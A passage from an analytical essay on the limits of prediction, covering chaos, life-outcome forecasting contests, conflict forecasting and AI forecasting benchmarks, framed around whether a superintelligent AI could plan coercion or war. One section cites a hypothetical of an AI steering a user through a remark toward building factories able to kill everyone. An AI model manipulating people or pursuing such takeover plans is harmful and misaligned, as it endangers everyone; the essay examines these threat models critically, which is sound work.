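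There is reason to be cautious about arguments that some forecast is impossible. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, an earlier estimate held that forecasting weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, because the forecaster would have to find a past state of the atmosphere that closely matched today's. AI weather models learned general patterns instead, and about 40 years of data were enough.

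A superhuman modeller might gain in a similar way by predicting a country's food supply or an army's desertion rate without following each person. But it would have to learn the average effect of individual decisions from past cases, and the averages might change once the bombing started. AI weather models have trouble with extremes beyond anything in their records, and for most countries a full-scale attack on the government and the power grid would be well outside the record. The weather models can also fail over long runs. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year and found three kinds of failure: becoming numerically unstable, drifting and failing to reproduce the seasons.

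### Chaos in brains

Jeffrey Heninger argues in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) that chaos also limits the prediction of people. Heninger reports that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the networks in sense organs behave chaotically in some conditions but not others. When they do, errors typically grow nearly threefold in less than a second. Heninger infers that where a brain is chaotic, even a copy as exact as physics allows would stop matching the original's activity after about a second. If so, simulating somebody's brain wouldn't let an AI predict exactly how they would respond to a threat.

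The evidence for chaos in the brain is strongest for individual cells and small networks. Electrical recordings from the whole brain are unpredictable, but researchers can seldom tell whether the cause is chaos or ordinary noise, except in unusual cases such as an epileptic seizure. The evidence that chaos in the brain makes behaviour unpredictable is weaker still. Heninger thinks it probably does for some aspects of human behaviour, and suspects that brains need chaos, because evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. This evolutionary argument is suggestive at best, since traits that do little harm can also persist. Heninger and Johnson describe the main questions about chaos in the whole brain as at least partly unsolved.

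Heninger also accepts that people are often predictable, either because the relevant parts of their brains are not behaving chaotically or because the chaos has predictable statistics. Two exact copies of a minister deciding whether to accept peace terms might have quite different brain activity within seconds. Both would still almost certainly refuse if the minister had opposed such terms for twenty years. But if the minister were torn, the copies could easily choose differently, and even a superhuman forecaster could only give the odds.

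Chaos in brains therefore probably matters most for close decisions, which coercion tends to produce. An attacker who wants to use no more force than necessary tries to push the other side's leaders just past the point where they would rather give in, and leaders are hardest to predict near that point.

### Chaos in societies

A society could be chaotic even if each person in it were easy to predict, because chaos can come from how people affect each other, and it could be fairly orderly even if individuals were hard to predict, because their differences might average out. To call a society chaotic in the technical sense, a researcher would have to show that small differences routinely grow until they dominate what happens.

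Meteorologists can test this for the atmosphere because they have equations for it and can run a model twice from almost the same starting point. Nobody has equations like that for a country, so the alternative is to find two moments in the historical record when a country was in nearly the same state and see how fast the two histories then diverged. But a country hardly ever returns to nearly the same state, its laws and technology change, and outside shocks keep affecting it. In a short record, chaos and random shocks look much alike. AI Impacts concedes that many complicated systems seem unpredictable but can't be proven chaotic. It thinks markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but that they are unpredictable more because traders look for patterns and respond to them.

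Small things have sometimes mattered a great deal in history. On 8 November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off there. He had cut the visit short because fog was expected to stop him flying back to Berlin.

No forecaster could have foreseen that fog a month earlier, so the weather can make a society unpredictable even if the society isn't chaotic itself. But one such case doesn't show that small differences usually grow, since people changed their travel plans on many other foggy evenings without affecting history.

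How much this matters for a war plan depends on how fast errors grow. Suppose a planner's estimate of a government's cohesion is off by 5% and becomes useless once the error has doubled three times, to 40%. If errors double every month, the forecast lasts three months, and data a hundred times more accurate would add almost seven more. If they double every day, the same improvement adds less than a week. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this rate for a country at war, and it probably differs a great deal between a bread shortage and a palace coup. Researchers can still measure how well anyone predicts social outcomes without knowing whether chaos causes the errors.

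### What a ceiling would mean for a superintelligence

Chaos most clearly rules out very long and delicate plans. In an example from AI Impacts, an AI makes a remark to its user that slightly changes the user's tone of voice in the next conversation, and this sets off a series of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. This is the most extreme form of effects-based planning. At least one step would almost certainly depend on a chaotic process whose outcome the AI could not predict.

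The wider dispute is about how far a machine could outperform people. Heninger and Johnson point out that the margin can be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that neither people nor machines can do it well, as with predicting a pinball after many bounces. Chess lies in between, and computers have been better at it than the best humans since 1997. A superhuman modeller would have a large advantage in governing or fighting a war if those tasks are mostly like chess, and a much smaller one if they are mostly like pinball.

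The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think long-term goals are closer to pinball. According to AI Impacts, they argue that detailed prediction is useful over short periods, but that over long ones nobody can do better than follow rules of thumb, which take less skill to use well. As evidence they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI at long-term tasks such as running a company.

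The Swedish data support this only weakly, because they show who gets these jobs rather than who does them well. Voters and company boards may choose people for charm or connections, and AI Impacts notes that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would produce the same pattern. Finding good rules of thumb can also take a lot of intelligence. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains in chaotic settings, but doubts that the gains fall close to zero.

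In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists intrinsic complexity among several things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Amodei thinks that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today, but expects AI to find ways around many of the limits on intelligence over time.

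Critics of the argument from chaos reply that it would also rule out human planning, since chaos is common, planning needs prediction, and nobody can predict chaotic systems for long. Yet people build companies, run vaccination campaigns and sometimes win wars. They do so by finding the parts of the world that are regular enough to rely on, and by correcting their mistakes as they go. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities. The AI weather models are a recent reason to doubt that, since training them revealed usable patterns in records that meteorologists had studied for decades.

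This reply is effective against the claim that chaos keeps a superintelligence close to human level. It helps effects-based planning less, because a planner who depends on one cabinet's decision can't always replace it with something more predictable. A modest advantage in forecasting could still matter. Two enemies face the same limits, and one that can forecast ten days ahead may regularly outmanoeuvre one that can forecast only five, even if neither can predict how the war will end.

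## Measured limits on predicting people and societies

Researchers have tested forecasts about people in several contests since 2017. Many teams predicted the same outcomes from the same records without seeing the answers, and the organisers scored their predictions. Most of these contests concern ordinary lives in peacetime, so they bear on war only indirectly, but they help show how much forecasting error comes from poor data, how much from poor models and how much from neither.

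### Dividing up the error

Suppose two children have identical survey data, including family income, test scores and the answers to every question. At 15, one has a grade average of 2.0 on the American four-point scale and the other has 4.0. A model that uses only these data must give both children the same forecast, and the best single forecast is 3.0. If the model predicts 3.5, its errors are 1.5 and 0.5, and the average of their squares is 1.25.

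Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, split this kind of error into two parts. Learning error is the gap between the model's forecast and the best single forecast for people with those answers. In the example it is 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look the same, which comes to 1.0. If *X* is what the survey records, *Y* is the outcome and *f*(*X*) is the forecast, then

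E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

The left side is the total error, and the two terms on the right are the irreducible error and the learning error. A better model or data from more families can reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error.

However, the error is "irreducible" only with the data from this particular survey. Suppose a new question shows that one child has grandparents who help with homework and the other does not. The children no longer look alike, and a good enough model could forecast both correctly. A ceiling found with one dataset therefore need not apply to others. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point about uncertainty in general, and adds that describing each case in more detail may increase the learning error, because the model then has fewer examples of each kind to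 learn from.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore divides uncertainty into three categories. More of the same data would remove the first, but only richer data would remove the second. The third would remain even if the forecaster knew the process that produces the outcomes.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that nobody can find out how much uncertainty belongs in the last category. A study can show how well people predict something with today's data and methods, but not how predictable it will become, because nobody knows what future researchers will be able to measure. This is a sound warning against claiming to have proved a limit. But if forecasters keep failing with very different kinds of data, that is still some evidence of one, and a planner has to work with the forecasts available at the time.

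### Reading an R-squared

Many of these studies report R-squared, which compares a forecast with simply guessing the average for everybody:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of the forecast's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

R-squared compares a forecast's squared errors with those from guessing the average every time. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For example, if four children have grades of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0, their average is 3.0. Guessing 3.0 for each gives squared errors of 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which add up to 2.5. A model that predicts 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5 has squared errors of 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5. Its R-squared is 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.8.

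Low R-squared scores are even less useful than they sound, because R-squared is calculated from squared errors. With a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if you guessed the average every time. With 0.05, it is about 2.5% smaller.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known contest, which used data from an American study of children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken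 part in job training. The teams saw these outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest.

None of the 160 teams predicted the outcomes well. The best R-squared was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the other entries. The teams used a wide variety of methods, but their forecasts were closer to each other than to the truth, and they mostly went wrong on the same families. A more sophisticated method would therefore probably not have predicted much better from the same data.

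The task was also easier than real forecasting, because the teams could learn from families who had already reached the same age. A planner predicting how households will react to a bombing campaign does not already know how half of them will react.

Predictions were also poor across a much larger set of outcomes than the original six. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

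The outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues could predict best mostly change slowly or follow a regular course, such as whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent (a score of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the typical model scored 0.35, only about 0.06 better than a model with a single variable. They used standard methods rather than the newest ones, and their results cover half of the families, since they are keeping the other half for a final check.

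Measures combining several answers were also easier to predict than single answers, with a median of 0.06 against 0.02, as one would expect if accidents partly cancel out.

### Why the forecasts missed

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They picked many of the children because their grades were far above or below the forecast of the best model, which had an R-squared of 0.19 for grades.

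One girl's father had died after the last survey the model could use. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 got 1.75 because that term he attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out and moved him back upstairs. Another girl did better than predicted with help from an elderly neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt, whom the survey had not covered in enough detail. A fourth child had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

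Better questions could have improved the forecasts in the last two cases, although the interviewers didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have done so for most families. The father's death and the move to the basement are harder cases because they happened after the forecast was due, so the forecaster would have had to predict them too.

Asking more questions also requires data from more families. A fairly simple model that includes 1,000 variables and every possible pair of them has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had data from only 2,121 families. An AI with good general knowledge of how families work could rule out many of the possibilities in advance. Lundberg and colleagues saw no sign that human experts had enough of this knowledge, and doubted that anyone ever would.

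They expect forecasts to be better over short periods because less can happen in between. This should help war planners, who often look weeks ahead rather than six years, but in a few weeks of war many people die, move or have their routines disrupted.

### Records of whole populations

Surveys cover few people, so some researchers turned to government records. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) drew on the Danish registers, which record the health, jobs, income and addresses of about six million people day by day. The researchers wrote each life as a sequence of events and trained a transformer, the type of model behind modern language AI, on these sequences. The model, life2vec, predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years.

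In predicting deaths, life2vec scored 0.41 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, about 11% better than the alternatives. The life2vec paper concludes that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with enough detail. The improvement is real, but a score of 0.41 is too low to support that conclusion. The model did better for people with more health records, which suggests that much of what it had learned was about illness. Illness is often a warning of death, but a government's records contain few comparable warnings of a change of policy.

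*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that tested more directly whether larger datasets help. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some entries used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, while others used registers covering nearly six million.

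The contest scored entries by F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its picks that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Forecast | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model using age, family and education | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| What people said they intended | 0.64 | not available |
| Best entry | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

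The registers covered thousands of times as many people as the survey but did not give better forecasts. Some of the gap in the table exists because births were more common in the survey group. Correcting for this lowered the survey model's score to 0.63, about the same as the register model's. But when both models made forecasts for the same people, the survey model was still more accurate. The register model improved little when its training data grew from about 100,000 people to 4 million.

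Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they planned to have a child. The nearest equivalent in war would be good information about what the enemy's leaders intend, which might be more useful than years of records about their country. But enemy leaders have more reason to lie about their plans than the Dutch respondents did.

Unusually, Sivak and colleagues estimated a ceiling on predictive accuracy. They simulated couples who always knew whether they wanted a child and always acted on it. The only remaining uncertainty was biological, covering how soon a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy survives, and whether contraception fails. Even a forecaster who knew every couple's plans would make some mistakes in this simulation. The range in the table depends mainly on how many births come from failed contraception.

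The best survey entry scored well below this ceiling, so biological luck doesn't explain all of its errors. The rest could come from missing information or from kinds of luck the simulation left out, such as a break-up or a lost job. Medical advances might also make some of the biological luck predictable. The ceiling is a useful estimate of one source of chance, but it doesn't show how accurate an ideal forecaster could be.

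The best recent case for better models comes from Germany. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) took a language model with broad knowledge from text and trained it further on the lives of about 65,000 people. Given part of a life, the model had to predict the next recorded event and the person's age at the time. It got both right in 35.3% of cases, against 15.0% for the best conventional model.

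Most of the improvement was in the timing. The language model named the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, only slightly more often than the conventional model (58.2%). Some of these events also follow from rules, as when the end of military service follows its start. In the Dutch contest, a language model and a transformer like life2vec both scored 0.57, just below the best conventional entry. General knowledge can make up for a shortage of cases, but so far not reliably.

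### When people copy each other

In these studies, what happens to one family mostly has little effect on the others. Where people copy each other, as deserting soldiers do, knowing each person's preferences may not be enough to predict what the group will do.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 visitors to a music website. Visitors could listen to the songs and download the ones they liked. Some chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The worlds started out the same, with every count at zero.

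The same songs did quite differently in different worlds. One song of about average quality, judging by what visitors chose independently, came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. The more strongly visitors could influence each other, the harder success became to predict.

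This is good evidence for the in-principle view, because the experimenters knew how good each song was and still couldn't have predicted which would win. It is not conclusive, since the worlds had different visitors, who arrived in different orders, and a forecaster who knew each visitor's taste might have predicted more. But that forecaster would have needed to know a lot about the first few visitors in particular.

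Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times Twitter users would retweet a post. They used a huge amount of data about users, content and past success, including how identical content had done before, but their best model explained less than half of the variance.

They also cite an earlier Twitter study whose model had an R-squared of only about 0.34 for individual posts, but about 0.98 when the researchers compared average predictions with average outcomes. The model could predict very accurately how a type of post would do on average, but not which posts of that type would spread.

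Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through an artificial network to estimate how accurate predictions could be. With perfect knowledge of the network and of each post's appeal, a forecaster could do much better than any real model had. But small errors in judging appeal, or slight differences in appeal between posts, greatly lowered the limit. They concluded that the real limit is probably close to the accuracy they had already achieved. That conclusion depends on how well their network resembles Twitter, and a society at war may work differently from both.

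Forecasts are much better once something has started to spread, since early success tends to lead to more. A government watching an uprising might learn more from its first three days than from years of surveys. This supports steering by repeated correction. Forecasts made after the start are less helpful to someone who wants to cause an uprising because, as Martin and colleagues point out, people can learn what to do to succeed only from a forecast made beforehand.

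### Simulated societies with known rules

In a real society, nobody can check whether a forecaster has understood the causes or only found a pattern that happened to hold. DARPA's *Ground Truth* describes a programme meant to avoid this problem by testing social science methods on computer-simulated societies whose causal rules the designers had written themselves.

Four teams built the simulated societies. Separate research teams, who didn't know the rules of these societies, collected data and ran experiments inside them. The researchers then had to explain what caused what, predict what would happen next, and prescribe actions that would bring about a chosen result. Prescribing is very close to what an effects-based planner tries to do.

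The programme ran in three phases. In the first, the organisers limited how much data the researchers could collect, as budgets do in real research. The limits caused a lot of frustration, and accuracy was lower than the organisers had hoped. In the second, they kept the rules almost unchanged and provided much more data. In the third, they made the societies more complex and gave the researchers full data for the prediction and prescription tests.

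This design comes unusually close to testing the knowledge view. If a lack of data was the main problem, the researchers should have done clearly better when they had more. In *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?*, Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues found no evidence that the availability of data affected performance, but some evidence that performance depended on how complex the society was and how well the researchers understood its causes.

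That counts against the simplest version of the knowledge view, that larger databases would have made the method work. It fits better with the view that planners needed to understand more, and a superhuman modeller might be much better at working out hidden rules. But the programme involved only a few teams and a few simulated societies, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from extra data.

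Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), one of the research teams, report in *Does big data serve policy?* that the labels on the data often led their analysts away from the rules that drove the simulation. People tend to assume that a variable with a familiar name works as it does in real life. An AI that had learned about societies from human writing might make the same mistake with a country that works differently from most. The researchers also found that no single method solved most of the problems, and that they did better when separate groups tried competing approaches.

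Simulations also let researchers run a society a thousand times from the same starting point with different random events, which is impossible with a real one. The spread of results shows how much uncertainty would remain for a forecaster who knew all the rules and the exact starting state. Researchers could give today's best AI systems the same tests and see how close they come to that limit. A good score would not prove that AI could predict real countries, but a poor one would be a strong reason to doubt it.

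### Forecasting armed conflict

VIEWS, a research project based in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict and runs forecasting contests. In the latest, which Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) describe in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, teams had to forecast the number of battle deaths in each country and how uncertain they were about it. According to one entry, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), teams submitted forecasts by the end of June 2024 for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The teams could not use hindsight, so such contests are much better evidence than models fitted to past wars.

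Forecasters can predict fairly well where violence will continue, because most countries stay at war or at peace from one month to the next. They are much worse at predicting when a war will start or stop. High overall accuracy can hide this weakness. Suppose 30 of 200 countries are at war, and over the next month two wars end and two begin. A forecaster who predicts no change will be right about 196 countries, or 98%, but will miss all four changes, which matter most.

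Weather forecasters measure skill, which is how much a forecast improves on a simple rule such as "tomorrow will be like today". Cantrell and colleagues used the same idea when they compared their models with a single variable. Similarly, a conflict model's accuracy means little unless the model beats a forecast of no change.

A Markov model shows why the timing of wars is hard to predict. It puts each country in a state, such as peace or war, and estimates the chance of moving from one state to another in the next month. If a war has a 95% chance of continuing each month and a peaceful country has a 0.5% chance of entering one, the forecast for next month is very reliable. Over a year, the chance that the war continues without a break falls to about 54%, and the chance that the peaceful country has entered a war rises to about 6%. Even if these odds are exactly right, planners can't use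 them to work out which month to prepare for.

The year the contest covered included both kinds of event. In June 2024 it was fairly safe to predict that people would still be dying in battle in Ukraine and Sudan a year later. It would have been much harder to predict from past casualties that Syria's government would fall in December 2024, less than two weeks after rebels began an offensive, or that India and Pakistan would fight for four days the following May.

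A model with better information might find a few peaceful countries where the monthly risk of conflict is 5% instead of 0.5%. Governments and aid agencies could use that to decide where to send diplomats or store food, even though peace would still be the most likely outcome in any month. These odds would help an effects-based planner much less, because the plan usually depends on a particular change happening by a certain date.

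## How well AI forecasts events and simulates people

The conflict models in the VIEWS contest mostly learn from tables of past violence. A general-purpose language model can also read the news, look up a country's history and estimate the probability of almost any event someone can describe. At the end of 2026, the best systems built on such models forecast about as well as the best people, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. AI has been tested less on simulating particular people or predicting the effects of an action, and the results are weaker.

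### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the forecaster gave event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will last the month, a 30% chance that a minister will resign and a 10% chance that a border will close. The ceasefire lasts, the minister resigns and the border stays open. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.49 and 0.01, so the score, which is their average, is 0.18. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

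A low score may only mean that the questions were easy. If one in ten events happens, a forecaster who answers 10% to every question scores 0.09. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares their scores with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It now reports a Brier index, on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Its published figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these results:

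| Forecaster | Brier index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

Superforecasters are people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others picked out for their unusually good forecasting records. Harford explains that a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't. The best forecasters therefore do much better than guessing, but are still closer to a coin toss than to perfect foresight. If an attacker were only 69% sure of each link in a six-link plan, and the links were independent, the plan would have an 11% chance of success.

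### Catching up with the best people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that the best model in 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models had already passed the general public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, or about a year of progress, and projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026.

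AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

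"Statistically indistinguishable" means that luck could plausibly explain the gap, which is a weaker claim than "equal". If the xAI and DeepMind systems were exactly as good as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still appear by chance about 15% of the time. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer new ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as the two sets of questions grow further apart. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

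The forecasting website Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving the same questions to AI bots and ten professional forecasters. It divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave, and the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer figures.

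| Tournament | Score of the bot team against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The individual scores are noisy because each tournament uses only about a hundred shared questions, but the improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be noise. For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to +2.37, so the bots may already have been slightly ahead of the professionals.

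The best individual forecasters are still mostly human. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the best ten.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest of about fifty questions. One came third in the spring, and by late August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to competing with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes these systems, but the contest results support the change of mind.

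De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is how much research it can do. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents published by Ethiopia's election board. A model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. That speed would have helped the staffs who built databases for operational net assessment.

### Reading the market

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI has caught up. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable because the test was meant to show the best that people can do.

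The other main objection is that the systems may be copying market forecasts. Half of the ForecastBench score comes from questions that also appear on prediction markets and forecasting sites, and some models receive the current market forecast along with the question. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the forecasts of one 2025 model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts it received. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the market forecast unchanged.

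Few forecasters improve on those numbers. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026. At least 442 had done worse than the price, and none had demonstrably beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. At the 2026 football World Cup, the best of four AI systems scored 0.471 over 104 matches, against 0.469 for the betting market, according to *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026). (Football matches can have three results, so these scores are not comparable with those above.)

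This matters for a military planner because nobody runs an open market on a secret attack, so an AI planning the attack would have no market price to use. The Metaculus tournaments are somewhat better evidence of independent skill because the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots, though bots can still look for prices on other sites.

Whether AI will go on to do much better than people is less clear. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think the irreducible error in such forecasts is high and that people are already close to that limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which quotes them, reports no decisive refutation and expects the next two years to settle the question. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the improvement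 in the Metaculus scores should soon level off.

The difficulty of beating markets fits their view, but a simpler explanation is that prices may already reflect most of what anyone can learn from public sources. A government with good spies could have information that prices don't reflect, so its forecasts might still improve a good deal.

### Distant events and wars

Most of these results concern the near future. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but by April 2026 only a fraction of its questions had answers, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Nobody yet knows how well the newest systems forecast politics several years ahead.

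Simulated worlds offer a quicker test. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast its later state. Nine models, including GPT-5.1, had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead. The score worsened to 0.287 at 150 turns and was 0.264 at 210.

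The two longer-range scores are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, so the models were too confident as well as short of useful information. In a related analysis, a model forecast ranges for how much money each civilisation would have. At the longest horizons, about half of the results fell below the model's 10th percentile, when only about 10% should have. Newer models may do better, but a planner would need to check this before trusting a confident long-range forecast.

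There are few good results for wars in particular. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from a database of armed conflict, but its overall score combines them with questions about share prices and interest rates. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested two older models on 660 cases in which violence might escalate. One model always predicted escalation in the countries that get the least attention, while the other, GPT-4o, never predicted it in those that get the most. A simple statistical model did better with eleven numbers about recent events and no information about which country they described.

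The language models seem to have relied on the countries' reputations, much like the human planners who planned against a stereotype instead of the real enemy. Current systems, which look up recent events before answering, would probably do better. Testing them fairly on past wars is hard because their training data may include the outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoided this problem by using a war that began after the models' training had ended.

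People and AI can also make the same forecasting mistakes. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year, but AI did solve one. One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts deny that there is a general problem. If there is, it probably comes from relying on the past when something new is happening, which would also hurt forecasts of the first attack of its kind.

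### Simulated people

A planner could ask an AI to simulate people instead of asking it to predict what they will do. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried this with 1,052 Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed each person for about two hours. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and asked it to answer surveys as that person would.

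The simulated people matched about 69% of their real counterparts' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their earlier answers. The headline result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second. The simulations were less accurate for economic games, in which people decide how to share or risk money. This is discouraging for a planner because those games are closer to real decisions than a survey is.

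A high match rate can also exaggerate how well a model predicts individuals, just as a forecast of no change can look accurate without predicting any new wars. Correlation is a stricter test because it measures whether the people who score higher than others also have higher predicted scores.

On that test, digital twins, meaning AI copies of particular people, have done poorly. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) built twins from people's answers to about 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin and its human was only about 0.2. If the relationship is linear, that accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, close to what the Fragile Families teams managed for their harder outcomes. The twins also varied less than the real people.

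Twins may still help estimate how a large population will answer on average, but they would help less with a small cabinet. An enemy's ministers are unlikely to give two-hour interviews, so an AI would have to build their twins from speeches, intercepted messages and the accounts of people who know them, and some of that material would be deliberately misleading.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices instead of their opinions. It was trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, such as gambling games and memory tests. Its accuracy was measured by how much probability it gave to the option a person picked next. By this measure, Centaur beat specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment, including for people whose choices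 were not in its training data.

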